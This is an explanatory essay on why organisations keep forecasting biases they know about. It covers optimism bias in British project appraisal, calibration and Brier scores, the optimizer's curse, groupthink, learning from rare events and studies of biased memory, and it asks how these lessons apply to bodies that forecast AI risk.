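# Why Institutions Keep Known Forecasting Biases, and Whether AI Risk Bodies Can Avoid It

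## What a persistent forecasting bias is, and which bodies forecast AI risk

A forecasting bias is a tendency to miss in the same direction across many forecasts. An organisation can discover its own bias by comparing its predictions with what happened, but some organisations have kept making the same error for years after documenting it and issuing instructions against it. Psychologists, economists and public administration scholars have offered several explanations. The problem is also relevant to the newer bodies that assess dangers from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because they have to forecast what AI systems will soon be able to do.

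British public spending is a well-documented case. Before a ministry pays for a road or a hospital, officials called appraisers estimate its cost, its benefits and how long it will take to build. In 2003 HM Treasury, the finance ministry, warned them in its *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* of a "demonstrated, systematic, tendency for project appraisers to be overly optimistic". The evidence came from the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald's study of 50 large public projects. A year later the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg repeated the warning for transport officials in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (2004). The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) described the bias as "well-established and continuing", and the current edition of HM Treasury's appraisal manual, *The Green Book* (2026), repeats the 2003 sentence almost word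 for word. Appraisers still add a percentage to their estimates to allow for the bias. In HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), this raises a £100 million estimate to £166 million. Ministries may repeat a warning out of habit, so only a comparison of estimates with final costs, before and after the 2003 guidance, can show whether appraisers improved.

### Bias, scatter and bad luck

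The simplest tool for finding a bias is the signed error, which is the outcome minus the forecast. If an appraiser expects a bridge to cost £100 million and it costs £130 million, the signed error is +£30 million. Averaging signed errors cancels misses in opposite directions, so any remainder indicates a tendency to forecast too high or too low.

The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists, illustrates the arithmetic with ten daily temperature forecasts:

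| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast (°C) | 5 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 22 | 13 | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Outcome (°C) | −1 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 18 | 10 | 16 | 19 | 23 | 24 |
| Signed error | −6 | −2 | +3 | −2 | −4 | −3 | −1 | +2 | +4 | +1 |

The signed errors average −0.8 °C, so the forecasts ran a little warm. (The meteorologists subtract the other way round and get +0.8.) Ignoring the signs, the average miss is 2.8 °C. Most of the error is therefore scatter, meaning misses in both directions. *Forecast Evaluation and Combination* (Diebold and Lopez, 1995) states that the mean squared error equals the variance of the errors plus the square of the bias. For these ten days that is 10 = 9.36 + 0.64, so the bias accounts for about 6% of the total. Much of this bias comes from bad luck on the first day, when the temperature fell to −1 °C. Without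 that day, the average signed error is −0.2 °C.

Bias and scatter need different remedies. Adding a constant to every forecast removes a bias but does not reduce scatter, and correcting for a single miss that was due to chance will usually make the next forecast worse. An average can also hide biases. If an organisation overestimates one class of project and underestimates another, its average signed error may be zero. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research therefore advises splitting a forecast record into groups of similar cases, provided each group is large enough to give a trustworthy result.

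### Scoring probabilities

Forecasts of danger are often probabilities, and a single probability is very hard to judge right or wrong. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecaster may have been mistaken, or the less likely outcome may simply have occurred. Across many forecasts, one can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of twenty events a 70% chance, about fourteen should happen.

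An early check of this sort comes from the US Weather Bureau, where the meteorologist Glenn Brier grouped 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) reports that rain was more frequent when the stated probability was higher. But rain fell on no more than half of the occasions in any group, including the one from 80% to 100%. The forecaster could tell wetter periods from drier ones but still needed to lower the high probabilities.

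Brier also proposed what is now called the Brier score. For yes-or-no events, it is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, which doubles every score. On that scale, ten actual forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of those ten occasions, so forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

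A forecaster who cares only about the score does best by reporting the probability they believe, which matters for any organisation whose staff might shade their numbers. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q and states p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Someone who believes 60% can expect a score of 0.24 by saying so and a worse score of 0.40 by claiming certainty.

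Brier scores can be misleading for rare events. If something happens once in a hundred trials, a person who always forecasts 0% gets an average score of 0.01, close to the perfect score of 0, without predicting the one event that occurred. A body that forecasts unlikely catastrophes could get an excellent score the same way. It would learn more by comparing its score with that of a simple rule, such as always forecasting the past frequency, and by forecasting the more common events that would come before a catastrophe.

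### A test for misses on the same side

Diebold and Lopez describe a simple way to judge whether repeated misses in one direction show bias, the sign test. If a forecaster is unbiased, each outcome is equally likely to fall above or below the forecast, like a coin toss. Suppose a forecaster makes twelve independent forecasts of project cost, and a critic says beforehand that the actual costs will be higher. The twelve outcomes can fall above or below the forecasts in 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely ways. Exactly ten costs are above forecast in 66 of these, eleven in 12, and all twelve in 1. If the forecaster is unbiased, the chance of ten or more is therefore 79/4,096, or about 2%.

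The figure holds only if the critic chose which direction to test before seeing the record. Someone who would have been equally struck by ten misses in the other direction should double it to nearly 4%. Selection can also make chance look like bias. Among fifty unbiased forecasters, one will probably show such a record, and people will write about that one. The sign test also checks the median error, whereas a bias in the signed error is a nonzero mean. Costs have a long upper tail, so more than half of projects will cost less than a correctly forecast average. The test might then indicate bias in a forecaster whose signed errors average zero.

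People most often misread such a record by overlooking the overlap between forecasts. Suppose a ministry forecasts growth over the next three years, every year. Each forecast shares two of its three years with the next, so a single financial crisis will fall inside three successive forecasts and push all three errors the same way. Those three misses contain roughly one piece of evidence. Diebold and Lopez point out that even the best possible forecasts will show linked errors when they overlap, and they suggest dividing the record into series that do not. Twelve annual forecasts, each looking three years ahead, give three series of four. Even if all four misses in a series fall on the side named in advance, the chance of that happening by luck is one in sixteen, which does not meet the usual 5% standard, so after a dozen years the ministry could not establish its own bias by this test. Forecasts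 made at the same moment can also be linked, because one unexpectedly capable AI model may prove a dozen predictions wrong in a week.

### Common forecasting biases

Optimism bias is the tendency to forecast lower costs, shorter durations or larger benefits than occur. It also occurs outside Britain. The Transport and Infrastructure Council's *Australian Transport Assessment and Planning Guidelines* cite a 2015 finding by Australia's Productivity Commission, worded much like the British Treasury's. The best-known form of optimism bias is the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate the time or money their own project will need even though they know earlier ones overran. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) observed the fallacy in scientists, writers and engineers, and noted that it often occurs even when underestimation carries a penalty.

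They traced it to what is now called the inside view, which means reasoning from the details of the case at hand. A builder finishes on time only if no delivery is late, no strike occurs and the weather holds. If ten independent mishaps each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 65%, but people do not work this out intuitively. Taking the outside view means setting the details aside and forecasting from the record of similar past cases. *Inside outside view*, a page on the online forum LessWrong, gives the example of a person who expects to do a fifth of a task each day and so predicts that it will take five days. If that person has always finished just before the deadline, and the deadline is thirty days away, the outside-view forecast is thirty days. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) later applied the idea to organisations, where managers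 tend to treat each decision as unique and so neglect the statistics of earlier ones.

An outside-view forecast is only as good as its reference class, the set of past cases it draws on. Kahneman conceded in McKinsey Quarterly that the outside view's striking success in one of his own projects was probably a fluke, but defended the method because a well-chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies. Something new may have no obvious class. For such cases, Kahneman and Tversky suggested comparing a different quantity, though they had not tested this systematically. Products with very different development costs, for example, may be comparable in the percentage by which they exceed their budgets. By the same reasoning, an organisation facing an unprecedented technology can still consult its own past forecasting errors.

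Overconfidence here means too much faith in the precision of an estimate. An overconfident forecaster gives ranges that are too narrow, but may miss above and below equally often, with no bias in the signed error. Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after learning an outcome, that one expected it all along. It especially harms learning, because a forecaster who misremembers the forecast finds no error to correct. The consultancy McKinsey recommends writing decisions down when making them.

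### Why a known bias may remain

Telling people about a bias may not cure it. Kahneman and Tversky compared mistaken intuitions to visual illusions, which still look right to a person who knows the trick. If the comparison holds, a correction has to come from a procedure outside the forecaster's own judgement, and a known bias survives as much because of how the organisation works as because of how its members think. A known bias can survive in three broad ways.

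The first is that nobody noticed the record. An organisation may know that its forecasts lean one way without keeping the figures that would show by how much. In Britain, for example, HM Treasury admitted in its original guidance that it lacked the data to recommend corrections for most operating costs, or for benefits that fall short, and encouraged departments to collect data for future estimates. Two decades later, the Department for Transport still found the evidence too weak to recommend any correction for operating costs. Some estimates existed by then, but the department judged them less robust than its figures for construction.

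A bias may also persist because someone benefits from it. The Department for Transport's list of possible causes of optimism includes organisations' interest in advancing their own projects and strategic behaviour by people involved in the decision. A low cost estimate helps a project win approval, and its promoters may have moved on before the full costs are known. The motive need not be selfish. Airport forecasters may reasonably predict fog too often, because a missed fog does far more harm than a false alarm. Anyone who later reads their record still needs to know whether they forecast what they thought was likely or overpredicted fog as a precaution.

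Finally, an organisation may correct a bias and then lose the correction when the official who understood it leaves, or when a new method replaces the old one and nobody carries the correction over. The uncorrected estimates still feel right, so later staff don't notice in their daily work that the correction is missing.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If nobody has noticed the record, showing it to the forecasters should change their forecasts. If somebody gains from the bias, showing the record should change little until the rewards change. If a correction was made and then lost, the signed error in the dated series should shrink for some years and then return. More than one explanation may apply in the same office, and it will often be impossible to distinguish them from a record of forecasts that omits the reasons behind them.

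### The bodies that forecast AI risk

An AI risk body is an organisation that assesses dangers from advanced AI, either a government institute or a team inside an AI company. Britain has the AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before and after release for dangerous capabilities, including how useful they are for cyberattacks and dangerous biology or chemistry. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own risk teams. Much of this work measures existing systems, but the British government also discusses preparing for the possibility of rapid and transformative effects in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), and preparation requires a forecast. Safeguards take time to build, so someone must start on them before any test has found the danger. Suppose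 a safeguard takes twelve months to build and a risk team expects a dangerous capability in twenty-four months. The team can wait a year before starting, but if it does and the capability arrives in eighteen months, the safeguard will be six months late. A team whose forecasting errors scatter evenly will sometimes be late and sometimes early, whereas a team that always forecasts such capabilities six months later than they arrive, and plans with no margin, will be six months late every time.

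## Theories of why an organisation keeps a bias it knows about

An organisation could keep a bias its staff know about through any of four mechanisms. Someone may benefit from slanting the forecast. Managers may approve the proposals whose estimates happen to be too favourable. Colleagues may share a comforting belief that they are unwilling to give up. Outcomes may be too infrequent for anyone to learn from them. Each mechanism can produce the same average overrun, but a remedy that works against one may not work against another.

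### Rewards for shading a forecast

Strategic misrepresentation means deliberately shading a forecast to win approval, money or reputation. In *Paying People to Lie* (2003), the economist Michael Jensen argued that companies encourage it when they pay managers for meeting a budget or target. Suppose a sales manager expects to sell 100 machines next year and will earn a bonus for meeting the budget. The manager helps to set the budget, so he forecasts 90 to make the bonus easier to earn. His superior suspects this and demands 110. They settle on a number that neither believes, and the factory plans its production from it. Jensen objected that the budget no longer contains the unbiased information that different parts of a company need to coordinate their work. Even after the budget is set, a manager who has met the target by November may hold back December's orders to get a head start on the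 next one.

Jensen's remedy, as Management And Accounting Web summarises it, is a linear bonus that does not depend on the target. If the company pays £100 for every machine sold, selling 100 machines earns £10,000 whether the manager forecast 90 or 110, so the bonus gives the manager no reason to bias the forecast. But the manager may still have another reason to inflate it, such as persuading the board to approve a new factory.

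The example also suggests a test. If rewards cause the bias, its direction should change with the reward. The same manager should forecast too few sales when setting a bonus target and too many when asking for the factory. A manager who was simply optimistic would forecast too many both times.

Forecasters who have no target to meet may still care about their reputation. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) models forecasters who want to seem well informed, or who compete to be the most accurate. Suppose the consensus forecast for economic growth is 2% and an economist has private evidence pointing to 4%. If the two deserve equal weight, the honest forecast is 3%. Clients who assume the economist is honest can infer the private evidence of 4% from that forecast, and will later judge the economist by how close the evidence came to the outcome.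 Because the economist expects growth of 3%, he or she would prefer clients to think the evidence pointed to 3%. The economist therefore forecasts 2.5%, which is closer to the consensus, to give that impression.

Clients may learn to expect this shading. Once they anticipate it correctly, it no longer fools them, and in the model the forecasts become vague instead. The economist might credibly say only that growth will be above the consensus, not by how much.

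A contest with a single prize leads forecasters to exaggerate their differences from the consensus. If fifty economists forecast growth close to 2%, another who says 2% has little chance of being the closest. A forecast further from the crowd is less likely to be right, but if it is, fewer competitors will have made a similar one.

This shading toward the consensus may not show up in the average signed error. An economist who shades will forecast too low when the private evidence is above the consensus and too high when it is below, so the errors can cancel out. To find the shading, someone has to check the forecasts above the consensus separately from those below it. But in a field where private evidence keeps pointing the same way, the errors will lean one way for years.

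*Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, reports a laboratory test of the reputational theory. Participants reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain in advance. The theory predicts this, because a forecaster is less protected by agreeing with a weak consensus. But participants also behaved in ways that the standard theory does not predict.

If rewards are the main cause, forecasters should do better when they forecast anonymously, or when their pay depends on a measure that favours honest probabilities, such as the Brier score. Training them or showing them their past errors should help little, because they already know they are shading their forecasts. Researchers still dispute how much of the overrun in public infrastructure comes from deliberate shading and how much from honest optimism.

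### Selection among unbiased estimates

An office can build up a biased record even if all its estimators are honest and unbiased. Suppose ten proposals have the same true value, and an estimator assesses each with a normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the office approves the proposal with the highest estimate, it will overestimate that proposal's value by about 1.54 on average, even though the errors average zero across all ten. The 1.54 is the expected maximum of ten independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

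The same arithmetic applies to costs. Suppose ten designs for a bridge would each cost £100 million, and the estimates have a standard deviation of £10 million. The lowest estimate will average about £85 million, so the design chosen for it will overrun by about £15 million on average. With a hundred designs, the average overrun would be about £25 million, so comparing more designs makes the forecast worse.

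The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Optimizer's curse*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes their simplest example, in which the best-looking of three equal alternatives is on average 0.85 worse than its estimate. Equal proposals are an extreme case. If one is much better than the others, it will usually win on merit, and luck will matter less. In a correction to their original paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced some faulty simulation results and confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

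A Bayesian calculation removes the curse by pulling each estimate towards the average for similar proposals. Let m be the average true value of such proposals, τ² the variance of their true values, and σ² the variance of the estimation errors. If both distributions are normal, a proposal with estimate V has an expected true value of

m + w(V − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

When all the proposals have the same true value, τ² is zero, so w is zero and every adjusted estimate equals m. This is correct because the estimates then differ only because of error. If true values vary as much as the errors do, w is one half. For example, if m is 0 and both variances are 1, the highest of ten estimates will average 2.18, but the true value of that proposal will average 1.09, so halving the estimate removes the bias. Choosing the proposal with the highest estimate does not bring the bias back, because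 the adjustment already accounts for how much of a high estimate is likely to be luck.

Adding the same percentage to every cost estimate can correct the average overrun but cannot change which proposal looks best, whereas shrinkage can change the ranking. With m still at 0 and τ² still at 1, suppose a novel proposal has an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 4, and a familiar one has an estimate of 1.5 with an error variance of 0.25. Shrinkage adjusts these estimates to 0.6 and 1.2 respectively, so the office should choose the familiar proposal.

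For this calculation, the office needs good values for m and τ², which it has to estimate from past projects or the current batch of proposals. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate such quantities together with the value of each proposal. The post's author co-wrote a similar article, published a year after theirs, that offered two solutions. Other researchers cited that article three times in twenty years.

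If selection is the cause, estimates for the rejected proposals should be slightly too pessimistic. In the example with ten equal proposals, the nine losers are on average 0.17 better than they looked. An office rarely learns this, because nobody builds the rejected bridges. It can, however, ask a second estimator to assess the winner without seeing the first estimate. If selection is the only cause, the second estimate will be right on average, but if the estimators share an optimistic habit, it will also be too favourable.

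An office that doesn't know about the curse may blame its estimators and replace them, train them or threaten their pay. New estimators will produce the same average overrun if their estimates are equally noisy. Training could help by making estimates more precise. Lecturing estimators about optimism would be a mistake, because it would lead them to overestimate the costs of proposals that nobody had selected.

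### Motivated belief in groups

People hold a motivated belief partly because it is pleasant or useful, and they protect it by noticing and remembering evidence selectively. In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou modelled how such beliefs spread through an organisation. People in the model care about both the future result and how they feel while waiting for it. Each can accept bad news or explain it away. Denial makes the wait more pleasant but leads to worse decisions, and each person weighs one effect against the other.

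Denial can spread through a group when colleagues' mistakes worsen the prospects of a member who faces the facts. Suppose a product team learns that its product will probably fail. A member who denies the warning expects a payoff of 10. A realist expects 4 if the other members accept the warning and cut their spending, but −2 if they deny it and keep spending. Each extra point a member expects gives half a point of comfort, but denial also leads the member to make bad decisions that lose 4 points. If the others accept the warning, denial brings (10 − 4)/2 = 3 points of comfort, which is less than the loss, so the member accepts it too. If the others deny it, denial brings (10 + 2)/2 = 6 points, which is more than the loss, so the member joins them. The same warning could therefore lead the same team to shared realism or shared denial, and in either state no member would gain by switching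 alone.

These figures are illustrative, but they follow the condition that the working-paper version of *Groupthink* calls "Mutually Assured Delusion". Denial is contagious when people expect to suffer from their colleagues' delusions, but people become more realistic when they expect to benefit from them. If the team's false hopes made everyone work harder and raised the realist's payoff from 4 to 6, denial would bring only 2 points of comfort and would be less tempting.

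The condition suggests that denial will spread most easily where people cannot escape the consequences of each other's errors. In a hierarchy, a manager's mistakes usually harm subordinates more than subordinates' mistakes harm the manager, so in the model subordinates adopt the manager's beliefs. A new leader could therefore change what a whole department believes without new evidence.

Bénabou's *Groupthink* slides include real cases. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia blamed NASA's "optimistic organizational thinking". An inspector general found that a division of the US Securities and Exchange Commission knew of many potential red flags before the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed but did not act to limit the risks. Such cases show that a warning can reach an organisation and have little effect, but they don't show why. An official who ignores a red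 flag may believe that all is well or may be protecting a career.

A private forecast with money at stake helps to distinguish misrepresentation from sincere belief. Someone who is only misrepresenting the prospects will bet against the official forecast, while a sincere believer will bet on it. But people may forecast better when paid for accuracy even if they weren't lying before, because the payment also increases what they lose by denying bad news. If it raised that loss from 4 points to 7 in the example, members would accept the bad news even when all their colleagues denied it.

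Showing the group its past errors may not work, since members can forget them or treat each one as an exception, and experiments have measured such distortions of memory. Reviewers who do not share in the group's gains and losses have less reason to join in the denial. An organisation can also protect dissenters, but it has to commit to doing so before the bad news arrives. Once a group is in denial, dissent makes the members uncomfortable, and they have a motive to silence the person they would earlier have agreed to protect. Bénabou also distinguishes this groupthink from group morale, in which shared optimism leaves the members better off, so an organisation may be reluctant to welcome every doubter.

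### Learning from thin evidence

Organisations learn well from some kinds of experience. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes research on aircraft factories in which the labour cost of the nth airframe was roughly C₁n⁻ᵃ, where C₁ is the cost of the first and a is a constant. If a is 0.32, each doubling of total output cuts the labour cost of an airframe by about a fifth. These factories repeated the same task many times and soon saw the results, whereas an office that forecasts the cost of one unusual project every few years gets no such practice.

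People may feel that they are learning even when they have little evidence. Levitt and March use the term superstitious learning for cases in which people feel strongly that they have learned something but have misjudged which actions led to which outcomes. In a boom, almost any method of forecasting sales will produce results that please the board, and the company will credit the one it used. In a slump, every method fails, and the company keeps switching methods without finding a better one. When a policy fails, its supporters tend to conclude that nobody pursued it vigorously enough, while its opponents tend to conclude that it was wrong. Some companies avoid judging their forecasts at all by never comparing the projected returns on their investments with the actual ones.

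*Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* tested the idea on a sample of US bank mergers and found that the more highly managers rated their previous acquisitions, the worse the next merger performed. The relationship grew stronger as managers gained experience, and was weaker where banks had systematically recorded what they knew. This is a correlation, and managers who were pleased with their earlier deals may have attempted harder ones. But the finding is hard to reconcile with the view that experience alone cures overconfidence.

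A competency trap can keep an office using an inferior method even when it can measure the method's results. Suppose the office's usual method misses by 10% on average, while a new one misses by 14% at first and by 6% once staff have mastered it, which takes five rounds of practice. If the office compares the two after one round, it will return to the old method, get more practice with it, and find the next alternative even less attractive. According to Levitt and March, the trap is less likely to hold if the new method is much better or if staff learn it quickly.

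Bad luck can have a similar effect. If a new method does poorly in its first year by chance, the office may drop it and never discover its true quality. The error from a lucky first year is corrected by later results, because the office keeps using the method. Researchers call this asymmetry the hot stove effect. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) proves that it can affect even people who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and that most such learners end up underestimating an alternative. An office that tried a bias correction only once, in an unlucky year, may therefore remain convinced that it does not work.

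An office may need years of outcomes to detect a bias in its forecasts. If the bias is half the standard deviation of the errors, the office needs about 31 independent outcomes for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. At three finished projects a year, that takes about ten years. Bias is even harder to detect in forecasts of rare disasters. If an agency believes the annual chance of an accident is 1% when it is really 3%, it would put the chance of ten years without an accident at 90%, when the true chance is 74%. Ten years without an accident is therefore weak evidence for either figure, but the agency may mistake it for proof of good judgement.

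*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) asked what organisations can do when history provides few cases. According to a US patient-safety agency's summary, the paper reviews two strategies. One is to study each event in more detail and from more angles. The other is to simulate experience, for instance by working out how a near-accident could have become a real one. The US National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) explains that aviation and nuclear power need such methods because they have few accidents to investigate, although they investigate each in great detail. Near-accidents are more common, but Levitt and March warn that the imagined part of any hypothetical history introduces errors of its own.

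The members of an organisation also have to agree on what an event meant, and they may settle on the wrong explanation. *The Politics of Learning from Rare Events* distinguishes a lesson's validity (how well it helps people understand and predict events) from its reliability (how widely and stably they share it). The article follows four parties after the ferry Estonia sank in 1994, and criticises earlier theories for assuming that everyone wants valid new knowledge to become public. A party that would bear the blame may prefer an explanation that is stable but not valid.

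If thin evidence is the main obstacle, an office should be less biased in forecasts it can check every month than in those that take a decade to check. Pooling records with similar organisations should also help, provided the cases are independent. If ten offices copied their lesson from the same failed project, they still have only one case between them. Rewards for accuracy would do little by themselves, because whoever pays them could not distinguish skill from luck in time. Thin evidence explains how a bias can survive, but not why forecasts lean in a particular direction in the first place. The evidence can become thinner still when experienced staff leave.

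### Why competition may not remove the bias

One objection to all four mechanisms is that accurate forecasters should eventually replace biased ones. A contractor that underestimates its costs should lose money, and clients should stop hiring a consultant whose forecasts fail.

This argument assumes that outcomes become known while somebody can still act on them. If a railway takes twelve years to build, a consultant can win several more contracts with optimistic forecasts before anyone can check the first. Managers respond to what they can already see. *Putting the individual in the context of the organization* draws on earlier work by Levinthal and March, who pointed out that organisations tend to learn myopically because nearby and recent feedback is more noticeable. The consultant receives the fee for a new contract this year, but the damage to their reputation may not come for a decade.

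Clients may also prefer a biased forecast. A minister who wants a railway has reason to hire the consultant whose forecast will help justify it, and competition between consultants will then favour optimism. Even if ten consultants all estimate the cost honestly, a minister who uses the lowest figure will get an underestimate because of the optimizer's curse, and inviting more consultants will make it worse. A prize for the single most accurate forecaster would create a different problem by encouraging forecasters to exaggerate.

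Some organisations, such as finance ministries, face little competition and do not go out of business when their forecasts are wrong. Levitt and March argue that organisations powerful enough to ignore competition are less inclined to learn from experience and become less competent at it. Competition corrects bias better where the forecaster bears the loss quickly. For example, a bookmaker who misjudges the odds on a football match can lose money the same afternoon.

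## Experiments on memory, feedback and debiasing training

Even quick feedback, such as the same-day results a bookmaker gets, corrects a forecaster only if the forecaster remembers it accurately and thinks it relevant to the next forecast. Psychologists and economists have tested both conditions, mostly by asking people about their past results and comparing the answers with the records. Other researchers have tried to reduce biases directly, through training or sessions in which people review their errors.

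### Managers who misremembered their rank

*Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2022) provides the most detailed workplace evidence, drawn from the records of a chain of food and drink stores. Each manager ran one store and competed for a bonus every quarter. The firm ranked the managers on profit against a target, sales growth, an undercover shopper's score and a regional manager's review. The median bonus was 36% of quarterly base salary for managers in the top fifth of the ranking and 13% for those in the bottom fifth. After each quarter, every manager received a table of everyone's rank and discussed the results with a senior manager, so they got clearer and more frequent feedback than most forecasters do.

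In late 2015 the researchers ran the study with 239 managers at their regular meetings. The managers sat behind dividers, could not talk or look anything up on their phones, and had a guarantee that the firm would never see their answers. The researchers asked them to predict which fifth of that quarter's ranking they would finish in, and paid about $22 for a correct prediction. They also asked the managers to recall their rank in the second quarter, which the firm had announced about two months earlier, and paid $1.50 for an answer within ten places of their actual rank.

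A third of the managers predicted that they would finish in the top fifth. Of all the managers, 47% finished in a lower fifth than they had predicted and 17% in a higher one. Economists call this overconfidence, but it is closer to optimism bias because most of the errors were too favorable.

The misses alone do not prove a bias. Managers who know that a rival café is about to close may reasonably expect a good quarter and then be unlucky. A statistical test that used only the predictions and outcomes could not rule out that the managers had reasoned correctly from such private information. The researchers therefore compared each prediction with a benchmark, the manager's most likely fifth according to a model based on their results over the previous eight quarters. Of the 77 managers with a long enough history, 48% predicted a better fifth than the model did and 21% a worse one. The average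 prediction was too high by the equivalent of about nine places out of a hundred. A cruder benchmark, the fifth in which a manager had most often finished, gave a similar imbalance of 43% to 25%.

Experience did not make the managers more accurate. Those with at least two years in the job predicted the right fifth 35% of the time, and newer managers 36%. The researchers calculated that two years of results should correct even fairly extreme overconfidence in someone who learned by Bayes' rule.

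The managers' memories of their past ranks may explain how the bias survived. About 56% recalled a rank more than ten places better than their true one, while 24% recalled one more than ten places worse. On average, they remembered finishing over 30 places higher than they had, in a chain of roughly 300 stores. Those who had finished near the top remembered their ranks accurately. The pattern remained when the researchers excluded the bottom fifth, who had less room to err downwards than upwards. Managers with better ranks still generally recalled better ones (the correlation was 0.71).

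Managers with flattering memories were also about 20 percentage points more likely to predict that they would place in a better fifth than the model predicted. This estimate comes from only 75 people, and its margin of error runs from roughly zero to 40 points. Huffman and colleagues repeated the analysis in 42 ways with a full set of controls. The link had the expected direction in 41 and was statistically significant in 30. These analyses show that the result does not depend on one choice of method, but they cannot make up for the small sample because they all use the same managers.

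The researchers then tested whether the memory distortion was large enough to account for the bias. They simulated managers who learned from their past results, some with perfect memories and others with memories as inaccurate as the real managers' were. Compared with the simulated managers with perfect memories, 45% of the real managers were overconfident and 26% were underconfident. Compared with those with inaccurate memories, the figures were 24% and 23%, so overconfidence was barely more common than underconfidence. The inaccurate-memory model could be adjusted in more ways to fit the data, but even its worst-fitting variant came closer to the real predictions than the perfect-memory models did.

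These findings are correlational, and a cheerful temperament might produce both the rosy memories and the rosy forecasts. But the study does show that a bias can survive years of regular, public feedback tied to large bonuses. Overconfidence did not reduce managers' bonuses either, as overconfident managers performed no worse overall than their colleagues. They tended to make higher profits and get lower customer service scores, and they hired fewer assistant managers than the firm's guidelines recommended.

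Managers in the study recalled the score of their local group of stores more accurately, and with less bias in their own favour, than the measures of their own performance. People may have less reason to misremember a joint result. If so, staff might remember a collective forecast more accurately than their individual ones, but this is a guess because nobody in the study made a collective forecast.

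### How bad news fades

The managers' memories were about two months old, so the study could not show when they became inaccurate. Zimmermann (2019), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, followed people after they received feedback on a test of cognitive ability. Good news had a lasting effect on what they believed about their performance, while bad news lowered their opinion of it only temporarily. They remembered the feedback accurately straight afterwards, but a month later their memories were biased in their own favour. A director who questions staff the day after a failed forecast may therefore be right to conclude that they have taken it in, even though they may later misremember it.

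Zimmermann also found that paying people for accurate beliefs weakened the bias, as Bénabou's model of shared denial would predict.

Memory of past results can mislead in two ways, which Walters and Fernbach (2021) measured separately in *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence*. An investor who gains 20% on one share and loses 20% on an equal investment in another has an average return of zero. Remembering a gain of 25% and a loss of 15% raises the remembered average to 5%, an error the paper calls distortion. Remembering the gain correctly but forgetting the loss raises it to 20%, which the paper calls selective forgetting.

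In one study, 144 investors recalled up to ten trades from the first half of 2020 that had most affected their portfolios, then looked up the actual top ten in their financial statements. The average return was 29.6% from memory and 21.6% from the statements. Part of the gap came from distortion, as investors remembered the same trades as having returned about four percentage points more than they had. They also forgot 40% of their losing trades and 30% of their winning ones. Investors who distorted more did not reliably forget more, but each tendency was separately associated with higher expectations of beating the market over the following year. An earlier study of 411 investors, who recalled two investments each, found the same link between overly positive memories and high expectations.

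In a third study, Walters and Fernbach randomly assigned 366 investors to look up either the returns on their two most consequential shares of the previous year or only the sectors in which they had invested most. Those who looked up sectors expected to beat the market by 9.2 percentage points, while those who looked up returns expected to beat it by 5.8. The researchers had also promised to give some participants $500 to invest, with a $1 charge for each monthly trade. Investors who had looked up their returns asked for 13 trades a month, compared with 16 in the other group.

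Looking up two numbers thus removed more than a third of the excess optimism. This is the clearest experimental support for keeping a written record of results and consulting it before each forecast. But the investors stated their expectations minutes after seeing the figures, and Zimmermann's results suggest the effect will fade. Walters and Fernbach also could not rule out that a disappointing return makes people less inclined to boast but leaves their beliefs unchanged. The investors who saw their records still expected to beat the market by nearly six points.

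### Self-deception or repetition

These results fit the theory that people distort their memories because they want to think well of themselves. The economist John Conlon has a more innocent explanation, that people like talking about their successes and remember best what they talk about. In his 2024 paper *Memory Rehearsal and Belief Biases*, participants listed a fixed number of school or college classes in which they had done well and a fixed number in which they had done badly. They were then randomly assigned to discuss either three of the successes or three of the failures with a chatbot.

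A week later, participants remembered 72% of the classes they had discussed and 46% of the others. They were then asked how likely it was that a class chosen at random from their original list was a success. Those who had discussed successes said 62% on average, and those who had discussed failures said about 45%. Participants did not allow for the effect of the conversations on what came to mind, even though their answers affected how much they earned. They had no reason to protect their self-image, since the question was about the list and not their ability.

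When participants could choose a topic, 45% preferred to discuss only successes and 10% only failures. Many said they enjoyed thinking about times they had done well. Just before participants chose, Conlon warned half of them that they would later earn money for remembering the mixture correctly. Only 3% of those warned mentioned any possible effect on their memory or beliefs, and the warning did not change their choices.

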